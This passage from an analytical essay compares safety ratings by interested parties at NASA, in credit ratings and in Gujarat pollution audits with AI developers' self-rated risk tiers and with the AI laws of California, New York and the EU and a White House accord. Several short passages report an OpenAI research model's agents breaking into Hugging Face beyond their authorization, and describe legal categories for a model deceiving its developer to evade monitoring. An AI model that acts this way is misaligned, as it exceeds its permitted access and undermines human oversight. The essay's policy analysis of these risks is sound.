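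The night before Challenger's launch, managers looked only at flights with damaged O-rings, which showed no clear pattern with temperature. The Rogers Commission later included the undamaged flights and found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below. Hot gas escaped through a joint in the right booster, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch.

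### Agreement on severity, disagreement on likelihood

People who agreed that a leak would be catastrophic could still disagree about whether to fly. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report by the physicist Richard Feynman, one of its members, reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was 22% on the engineers' figure and 0.025% on the managers'. By the time the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

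The C / (C + L) rule shows why this difference mattered more than the rating. Suppose that grounding the fleet for a redesign would cost $1 billion, that losing a shuttle would cost $9 billion, and that NASA would otherwise fly 25 more times before the new joint was ready. Under the rule, NASA should ground the fleet if the chance of a loss over those flights is above 10%. Even if the joint accounted for only half of the engineers' figure, that chance would be about 12%. A manager who believed the lower figure would keep flying, even while accepting the Criticality 1 rating. OpenAI's framework allows the same kind of disagreement.

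### Columbia: downgrading after survival

Pieces of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle's external fuel tank during launch. NASA's design requirements did not allow debris to hit the shuttle, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found that managers had come to treat foam strikes as a "turnaround" problem, meaning damage to repair before the next flight, rather than a danger to the current one. The board also found that NASA did not fully understand why some areas of the tank shed foam on almost every flight (Spaceflight Now, *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*).

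Safe landings after foam strikes are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If 100 flights in a row survive foam strikes, the chance of disaster could still be as high as 3% per flight, because a 3% risk would produce such a run about one time in 20. Large pieces of foam come off less often, so the evidence about them is much weaker. Six safe landings after large pieces had come off would be compatible, by the same standard, with a 39% chance of disaster each time.

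On 7 October 2002, a piece of foam broke off a ramp near the front of the shuttle's external tank and hit a ring that attached the tank to one of the boosters. BTW Media reports that the foam visibly damaged the ring but not the shuttle, and that the mission's success became part of the case for flying again. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the event as an "in-flight anomaly", as NASA had classified earlier known foam losses from that part of the tank. Managers instead assigned an "action", an instruction to find the cause and propose a remedy.

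The programme had to resolve an in-flight anomaly, or show that it did not threaten safety, before the next launch, whereas an action only had a due date. Managers first set the due date for early December, after the next scheduled launch, and later moved it until after Columbia's planned return in February 2003. Two shuttles, the second of them Columbia, flew in the meantime.

A higher class would have required managers to resolve the anomaly before the launches. It would not have guaranteed a grounding, because they could have closed the anomaly with a written argument for flying, as their predecessors had repeatedly done with the O-rings.

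A large piece of foam hit Columbia's left wing during its launch on 16 January 2003. This time the strike was given a serious label, "out-of-family", which meant it was outside the programme's previous experience (NASA, 2013). Written rules then required the contractor that ran most shuttle operations to bring in NASA's own engineers, and it did. But the label did not give those engineers enough influence over the managers, who turned down their requests for photographs of the wing in orbit. The foam had broken the wing's heat shield, and Columbia came apart during its return to Earth on 1 February.

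### Starliner: a class withheld for 21 months

NASA also classifies events after they happen. Its most serious class, the Type A mishap, covers events that cost at least $2 million, destroy a crewed craft, or involve an unexpected departure from controlled flight, with some exceptions, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). The class determines who investigates, because a Type A mishap requires an independent review.

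In June 2024 Starliner carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached, and it could no longer move forward or fully control its direction. Controllers and crew recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked. NASA later brought it back empty, and another thruster failed on the way down. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes the investigators' conclusion that losing the one remaining backup would have killed any crew on board.

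NASA did not at first declare Starliner's 2024 flight a mishap. It had used a similar procedure when less was at stake, designating the capsule's troubled 2019 flight, which carried no crew, a "high visibility close call". On 19 February 2026, NASA formally classified the 2024 flight as a Type A mishap because of the loss of control near the station and the financial damage.

There are two explanations for the delay. In *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026), a letter to staff, NASA's head wrote that costs had passed the Type A threshold "by a factor of one hundred" and that concern for the programme's reputation had influenced the decision. The NASA Office of Inspector General, in *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, instead blamed ambiguous rules on reporting mishaps. The rules may well have been unclear about a brief loss of control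 that the crew survived. Ambiguity seems a less convincing excuse for missing $200 million in costs, though some of those costs would have become clear only later. Both explanations can be true, since an ambiguous rule makes it easier to choose the class that protects a programme.

The missing classification affected decisions while the astronauts were still in orbit. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that advises the agency and Congress, found that staff at NASA and Boeing were confused about who had authority to decide and who owned the risk. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the panel, argued that an early declaration would have "dramatically improved" communication about how to bring the crew home. SpaceQ reported that the panel asked NASA to rewrite its rules to require a timely declaration after any event affecting the safety of a crew or spacecraft.

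The delay in classifying the flight also meant that the Commercial Crew Program, which had managed and defended Starliner, initially investigated itself. NASA did not set up an independent team until February 2025, about five months after the capsule landed, and the team finished in November. The inspector general reported that NASA took 21 months to classify the flight and that the resulting delays persist. By September 2026, Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026) reported that astronauts would not fly on Starliner until 2028. The main reason is that the capsule needs further redesign, so an earlier classification would have saved only part of that time.

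The correct class is also very broad. It includes the losses of Challenger and Columbia, but also a NASA research plane's recent wheels-up landing, in which nobody was hurt. Isaacman had to explain that he was not comparing Starliner with the shuttle disasters. Managers who worry about a programme's reputation have more reason to resist a label when the public associates it with 14 deaths.

### Normalized deviance or deliberate disregard

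Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) gives the best-known sociological explanation of the Challenger disaster, the normalization of deviance. Engineers notice a part behaving in a way its design did not allow, study it, decide that the risk is acceptable, and fly. After the flight succeeds, they come to see the new behaviour as normal, and they judge the next, slightly worse result against it instead of against the original design. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule or knowingly gambling with lives. In Vaughan's account, NASA's staff largely followed their procedures, and the pressure to keep flying had already shaped what they thought reasonable.

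The rival explanation is that managers understood the danger and put the schedule first. The presidential commission came closer to this view. According to *Power to Explore*, it concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous, and had failed to tell senior officials or act promptly. Only the claim that they knew contradicts Vaughan's account, because people who have normalized a danger should still have recognized it.

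Much of the evidence on the O-rings fits Vaughan's account. Mulloy agreed with a commissioner that NASA had raised the amount of erosion it would tolerate as it saw more. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a written briefing that listed the past damage, called for faster work on a repair and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. They probably would not have prepared it if they had been hiding a danger they fully understood.

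Other evidence is harder to reconcile with Vaughan's view that managers had come to see the damage as normal. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned the company's vice president of engineering in writing that a field joint could fail with "loss of human life". His colleague Robert Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping boosters, though he told the commission he had not said so "to the right people". These engineers did not regard the damage as normal. The statements about why NASA approved the 1983 waiver, and Marshall's failure to report the launch constraint, also suggest that the schedule mattered more than the paperwork shows. Vaughan's explanation fits the years up to 1984 well, but it is harder to believe that managers still saw nothing unusual after a ring had failed outright and the erosion model had proved badly wrong.

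Before the Columbia accident, NASA had long treated foam loss as a maintenance matter, which is close to a textbook case of normalization. The October 2002 decision looks more like a result of schedule pressure, because managers broke with their own practice of classifying such losses as anomalies. CAIB found that the goal of finishing a section of the space station on time had encouraged them to keep flying.

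Starliner shows signs of both. Its thrusters had failed on both earlier test flights, and Isaacman wrote that investigators often stopped at the immediate cause, applied a fix, or accepted the problem as unexplained. OpenAI's responders did something similar before the Hugging Face breach. But the decision not to declare a mishap is the best evidence for deliberate disregard in any of the three cases, because Isaacman, as head of NASA, has acknowledged the motive. This was easier for him because he took office after the events and was criticising his predecessors, but investigators also heard about strong advocacy for the programme in their 66 interviews.

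The two explanations call for different remedies. If managers sincerely believe a hazard is harmless, punishing them does little good, but a waiver that lapses whenever the damage exceeds the prediction would at least make them argue the case again from the original design limit. If they know about the danger and fly anyway, they can renew such a waiver as easily as Mulloy waived his own constraint, so someone who is not responsible for the schedule must have the power to renew it instead.

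## Mortgage securities and factory audits: what happens when the rated party pays

Unlike NASA, an outside rater has no launch date to meet. But when the rated company chooses the rater and pays its fee, the rater has an incentive to keep that company as a customer. Economists have measured how this incentive affected ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis and pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

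### How a grade set a bank's capital

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold investors the right to the repayments. They cut each pool into slices called tranches. The junior tranches took the first losses, so a senior tranche was safe if the tranches below it were thick enough. Banks also sold collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which applied the same method to a pool of other debts, often including mortgage securities.

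The bank arranging a deal chose a credit-rating agency to grade the tranches, and the issuer paid for the grade. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, report that offering documents typically made a minimum grade a condition of the sale. An arranger who could not get that grade had to change the deal or pay a small fee to break the contract and use another agency. Arrangers also had free use of the agencies' software, so they often knew the likely grade before they asked for it.

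Bank regulators relied on the same grades. Under the US rules of the time, a bank holding $100 of mortgage securities needed $1.60 of capital to absorb losses if the securities were rated triple-A, the highest grade, and $8 if they were rated BBB, several steps lower. The grade therefore determined the safeguard, as an AI risk tier does. An inflated grade understates the danger, and grading BBB securities as triple-A would cut the required capital by 80%.

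The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that grade. According to the Commission staff's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, Moody's, one of three large rating agencies, rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of collateralized debt obligations between 2000 and 2007.

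A security can be downgraded without losing its holders much money, however. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, found that triple-A mortgage securities issued up to 2008 had lost only 2.3% on average by the end of 2013. The 83% downgrade rate therefore exaggerates buyers' losses, although 2.3% is a lot for a grade that was supposed to mean almost no risk. Neither figure shows that payment biased the ratings, because an honest agency might also have missed the nationwide fall in house prices.

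### Raising the grade above the model's answer

A better test of bias is to compare an agency's grades with its own calculations. Griffin and Tang did this for 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from one of the three large agencies. The agency's model estimated how much of each CDO qualified for a triple-A grade, and its staff could then choose a different figure.

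When the agency adjusted the triple-A share given by the model, it raised the share in 84% of cases. On average, it gave triple-A status to a further 12.1% of the deal. The adjustments were largest in the fifth of CDOs with the smallest triple-A share under the model, where the agency raised the average share from 42.6% to 69.4%. This shrank the junior tranches protecting the triple-A investors from 57.4% of the deal to 30.6%. In the fifth with the largest share, the average adjustment was close to zero.

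Griffin and Tang checked whether the adjustments reflected information the model left out, including the experience of the CDO's manager, insurance and extra collateral, and found that none of these factors explained them. CDOs with larger adjustments were also downgraded more severely later. The defence that the crash was a rare event nobody could have foreseen does not easily explain this difference, because the crash hit all of these CDOs.

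The agency also fell short of its published standard for how rarely a triple-A tranche should default. In the published 2012 version of Griffin and Tang's study, 91.2% of triple-A CDOs from before April 2007 met only the standard for AA, the next grade down. When both departures are counted, the average triple-A tranche had the protection that the agency's rules required for BBB. A bank that held such a tranche at the triple-A capital rate would have had a fifth of the capital required for BBB.

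The Commission criticised the agencies for letting mathematical models replace judgment. Griffin and Tang's results suggest that judgment made this agency's grades less accurate. The model may have been too optimistic about house prices, but its output did not depend on keeping a client. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can also depart from test scores. Outsiders could more easily judge how it does so if OpenAI always published the score, the adjustment and the reason.

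A bias can be large without an obvious conspiracy, and can leave almost no trace in what people write to each other. The president of Standard & Poor's, another of the three agencies, told Congress in October 2008 that there was no evidence of misconduct by its analysts. Griffin and Tang thought this seemed correct as far as the documents went, since federal examiners had looked at more than two million emails and found little beyond a few embarrassing ones.

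### Was it the payment?

The 916 CDOs alone cannot show that payment caused the bias, because the sample has no comparison group of CDOs with ratings paid for by investors. Staff might have raised the grades out of optimism, without thinking about fees.

*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compared two departments of one agency. The ratings department graded new deals, while the surveillance department monitored existing ones and had different financial incentives. The ratings department made more favourable assumptions, and the agency was more likely to downgrade the CDOs where it had made them. Changes in the underlying debts and the time between the two departments' reports did not explain the gap. General optimism at the agency does not explain it well either, since both departments belonged to the same company.

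Competition seems to have made the problem worse. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) found in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* that agencies adjusted their grades upward when a competitor was more lenient. The threat of switching agencies may have been enough to get an issuer a higher grade.

Some reformers blame regulation instead. Many rules required an investment-grade rating from a recognised agency, which gave the few recognised agencies a near-monopoly. Coffee (2014), in *Ratings Reform*, reviewed the evidence and sided with those who blame payment by the issuer, though he thought regulation could explain the lack of competition. The two explanations are fairly compatible, since regulation made people need the grade whether or not they trusted it, and payment by the issuer gave the agencies a reason to be generous.

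### The factory audits in Gujarat

An experiment can separate incentives from optimism much better than old ratings can. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran one with Gujarat's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure its air and water pollution.

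The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo and colleagues that audits under the old system were unreliable, despite its formal safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw its certificate for a false report. But plants paid auditors about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, well below the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so auditors were presumably inventing some of the readings.

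The experiment covered all 473 plants that qualified for an audit in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 of them to a changed system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed in the old one.

| | Old system | Changed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Researchers assigned auditors at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees ($900) |
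| Spot checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely an auditor's readings matched the spot checks |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at some plants in the old system, so Duflo and colleagues could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups.

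| Measure | Old system | Changed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Spot-check particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely put within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, while 59% of the spot-check readings were over it. Auditors most often reported readings just under the limit, probably because a narrow pass attracts less attention than a wide one. The changed system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported too many narrow passes.

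Nine audit firms worked in both systems at once in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when they worked under the changed rules. The same firms reported differently when different people chose and paid them and when someone might check their work, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

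About six months after the last audits, plants in the changed system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). The reduction was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11, although they had good reason to think those readings were real.

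The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because nearly all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator rarely shut down a plant slightly over the limit, but it threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Better audits reduced pollution mainly at plants where a truthful report would have brought a serious penalty.

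### Which change made the difference?

The experiment shows that auditors responded to incentives, but it could not test whether moving the payment to a central pool would have worked alone, because every plant in the changed system received all the changes together.

The bonus probably made reports more accurate, but the evidence is indirect. Pollution readings in the changed system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no similar jump under the old system. Plants did not receive the bonus at random times, so something else that season could have caused the jump. Duflo and colleagues also found tentative evidence that the spot checks helped. Audit firms that had recently been spot-checked reported more accurately at plants in the old system, apparently because they realised that someone might check those plants too.

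Higher pay alone probably does not explain the improvement. It would have made firms richer whichever plant they were auditing, yet they reported more truthfully only at plants under the changed rules. Without checks, an auditor could have kept the extra money and still invented the readings. Spot checks alone might also have failed, since a firm with a reputation for leniency would still have attracted clients. Duflo and colleagues considered the changes complementary, which seems right. If so, a government that copied only the cheapest change could not expect the same results.

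The experiment also lasted only two years. With more time, plants or auditors might have learned to bribe the people doing the spot checks. Roughly 30% of the plants submitted no audit in each year, though the rate was similar in both groups.

### Can reputation keep raters honest?

The opposing view is that a rater would be foolish to risk its credibility for one client's fee, because its business depends on being believed. Covitz and Harrison (2004), in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*, tested this with about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and Standard & Poor's, examining how far the bond market had anticipated each downgrade. If agencies were protecting valuable clients, they would downgrade them late, after investors had seen the trouble coming. Covitz and Harrison concluded that concern for reputation outweighed the interest in keeping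 clients happy.

That result is believable for ordinary bonds. A large agency rates thousands of issuers, so losing one matters little, and market prices show quickly when a grade is out of date. But CDO buyers often had little reliable information beyond the grade, and the big losses came years after many of the deals.

If a lenient grade brings an agency $1 million in extra fees, and exposure would cost it $50 million in lost business, leniency pays whenever the chance of exposure is below 2%. Frequent market prices can keep the chance above 2%. Under Gujarat's old audit system, almost nobody remeasured the pollution, so the chance of exposure was close to zero.

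Reputation also depends on whose opinion the rater values. A Gujarat auditor could win business by being known among plants as lenient. Duflo and colleagues also found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy charged higher prices in the same market, so reputation had some effect, but clearly not enough. A VoxEU column argues more generally that worrying about reputation is not the same as worrying about reliability. For example, an agency that fears embarrassment can stay close to the consensus, because if it is wrong, many others will be too.

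The CDO evidence is harder to reconcile with the reputation argument. The agencies had reputations built over decades, and there were only three large ones, which in theory should have made each more careful. Griffin and Tang still found that the adjustments made ratings worse. Raters probably do protect their reputations by being accurate when errors are discovered quickly and the people choosing the rater want accuracy. Neither condition held well for CDOs or under Gujarat's old audits.

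### How far the comparison holds for AI

AI developers have a similar conflict of interest. They mostly rate their own models, so their stake in the result is even more direct than that of an agency hoping to keep a client. This does not mean that they always rate too low. Anthropic's and OpenAI's precautionary biology ratings in 2025 leaned high, perhaps partly because both companies wanted to look responsible. Still, the rules meant to keep Gujarat's auditors honest did little until someone checked the readings.

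The remedies are harder to apply to frontier AI. Random assignment needs a pool of interchangeable auditors, and Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the first year of the experiment. Only a few organisations can test a frontier model, and they specialise. Irregular focuses on hacking, for example, and Apollo Research on deception, so there might be only one qualified reviewer for a given risk. Reviewers are not always financially independent either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts in the field own shares in the companies.

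Changing who pays AI auditors would also leave much of the pressure on them in place. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) favours letting a regulator choose the auditors or paying them from a central fund, but a fund could replace only the fee, and auditors would still need the developer's permission for access. A Gujarat plant that refused an audit risked closure, whereas an AI developer can usually decide what a reviewer sees. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, yet it needs access from several developers to do its work.

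Of the measures in the package, spot checks depend most on what a reviewer is rating. The colleges in Gujarat could return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant. Similarly, a second team could rerun a hacking test on a saved copy of a model, but nobody can safely measure whether the model would help cause a catastrophe. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was a serious attempt to test one step towards a catastrophe, but it was too slow and imprecise to serve as a spot check. A bonus for accuracy would be useless for rating catastrophic risk, because nobody knows the right answer in time to pay it.

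Safeguards are much easier to check than capabilities. The contractors' platforms lacked a biological filter for eleven months. If an outside checker had tested a random fifth of the routes to Anthropic's models each month, the rate of the spot checks in Gujarat, it would have had about a 91% chance of noticing the missing filter in that time.

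## What laws and agreements attach to a developer's own rating, and who may check it

Frontier AI developers write most of their own limits, whereas Gujarat's regulator set the pollution limits and could send someone to recheck a chimney reading. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that rely partly on developers' own frameworks, and six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. These regimes differ most in who can see the evidence behind a rating and in what happens to a developer whose rating is wrong.

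| Regime | Who assigns the tier | Who may see the evidence | Who may overrule the rating | What a wrong rating can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer | The public sees summaries; a state office gets confidential summaries about internal use | Nobody | Up to $1 million per violation, but only if the developer broke its framework or misled people |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer | A new state office receives developers' reports | Apparently nobody, though the office can write rules | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
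| European Union, AI Act | The law presumes "systemic risk" above a computing limit; the developer sets tiers within that class | The European Commission, which can demand documents and access to the model | The Commission, which can order safeguards or a recall | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | The developer | An auditor the company hires and a committee of its board | The company's own board | Nothing in law |

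### California: publish a framework and follow it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also write, publish and comply with a framework.

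The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the internal use of models. The law does not set any thresholds or specify how well a safeguard must work. A developer could set its biological threshold so high that no foreseeable model would reach it, and its description would still seem to satisfy this part of the law.

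SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

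This definition omits some of the dangers that developers rate. If a criminal closely directs a model during a cyberattack, a human is overseeing it, so the attack may fall outside the definition however much damage it does. The definition also leaves out a doubling in the pace of AI research. Because the law defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks, a court might decline to enforce promises about other dangers.

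Developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the largest developers must not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest and reasonable under-rating breaks neither rule. This exemption seems right, because companies would publish less if they were penalized for every mistaken judgment. A company would find it harder to defend a rating that contradicted its own evidence, as Boeing's simulator result contradicted its assumption about pilots.

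When a large developer makes a new model available to others, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It can redact trade secrets and security details if it explains the cuts and keeps the full version for five years. For models it uses internally, such as the OpenAI research model that broke into Hugging Face, the developer instead sends confidential summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that lawmakers removed assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure rules while debating the bill.

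### Incidents, whistleblowers and penalties in California

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law recognises four kinds of incident, and three require actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it.

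The Hugging Face break-in is not known to have injured anyone, so it would probably have to qualify under the deception category. OpenAI had told its agents to attack test targets, but not to get around the company's own security, so the exemption for tests might not apply. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly confirms that lawmakers deliberately narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. This spares developers a lot of paperwork, but it excludes near misses from those categories, and near misses are often the best evidence that a rating is too low.

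The law protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Lawmakers removed contractors from these protections, although contractors, such as those on Anthropic's feedback platforms, may be the first to notice a missing safeguard.

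Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. An outsider who files a complaint, as The Midas Project did about GPT-5.3-Codex, cannot take the case to court and may never learn whether the state is investigating.

### New York: similar duties and a regulator that can write rules

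New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. She had signed an earlier version in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments brought it closer to California's law.

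New York's law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. All frontier developers must publish reports on their models and report critical safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. They have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the final text lowered the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. It also dropped a requirement to publish the safety plan before releasing a model.

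New York's law differs from California's mainly in that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the office can make rules. It could use that power to ask for more detail about how developers set and apply their tiers. The office has not opened yet, so it is hard to predict whether it will do so, or whether the courts would let it go as far as setting minimum thresholds.

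### The European Union's computing limit

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets part of the classification itself, presuming that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must notify the Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. In the notification, it can argue that the model's particular characteristics make it an exception. If the Commission disagrees, the model stays in the class. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months.

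Developers in this class must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes these duties in more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

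That chapter requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. They must explain what safeguards each tier would require and leave a safety margin for error. The Code also requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation overlaps with persuasion, which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework no longer rates.

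Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they search early and fail to find anyone qualified. The second exception is realistic, given how few organisations can test a frontier model, but it makes the duty weakest for the most specialised tests.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, require more safeguards, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. For a company with a worldwide turnover of $30 billion, the maximum fine is $900 million, which is 900 times California's maximum for one violation. Of the four regimes, only this one gives a public authority clear power to see the evidence for a rating and act on its own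 conclusion.

### Which models a computing limit misclassifies

Regulators like computing limits because a developer can estimate how much computing a model will need before training starts. A common approximation multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens in the training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European limit. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is over the limit, so its developer would have many more duties even though the model is unlikely to be much more dangerous.

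The limit is too strict for a large model trained badly or on poor data. It can also be too lenient, because training methods improve. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train one year would take 10^25 the next and about 3.3 × 10^24 the year after, which is well below the limit. Both laws cover general-purpose models, so a specialised model trained only on DNA could fall outside them at any size.

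Counting training operations also doesn't account for what people do with a model afterwards. Thousands of copies of OpenAI's models pooled their work in the Hugging Face incident, but the training count is the same however many copies run.

The computing limit makes little difference for the leading developers, since their main models are probably all far above it. It doesn't distinguish GPT-5.6 Sol from Astra, for example. Regulators can use the limit as a simple first filter to decide whom to watch, but it is little help in deciding which safeguards a particular model needs.

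### What the White House accord asks auditors to examine

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The administration calls AI "super intelligence", and its later statements list Musk's company as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the two-page document creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

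The accord has four layers. A company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a detailed news agency account of the text, describes the auditor's task as assessing whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The account does not mention risk tiers or thresholds. Capability monitoring is one of the controls, so an auditor could reasonably check whether a company ran its planned tests. But that wording does not require the auditor to judge whether the company drew the right conclusion from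 those tests, so an auditor could find every control working at a company that had put its model one tier too low.

Tier assignments appear to be outside the required audit, although a company could choose to include them. The White House said in December that the companies had agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That broader phrase could include the rating, but the statement seems to have been about dates and probably wasn't meant to expand the auditor's task.

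Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that the companies accepted:

| Date | What the company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal safety team, hired an external auditor, and announced a plan and timeline for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aimed to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

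Stan points out that the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The auditor would also start before the company's minimum standards were due, so it might have little to audit at first.

The accord also does not define who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that it leaves open questions of qualifications, independence and conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with very different audits. An auditor might review controls it had helped design, or accept a scope that excludes the main risks. Another auditor, writing in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argued that rules would also protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless competitors. Both work for firms that sell such assessments and would gain from a rule that favoured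 accredited auditors. Their complaint is still sound, because the accord lets each company choose and pay its own auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system.

Even so, an audit limited to controls could be useful, since it could catch failures like Anthropic's missing biological filter.

### Government testers

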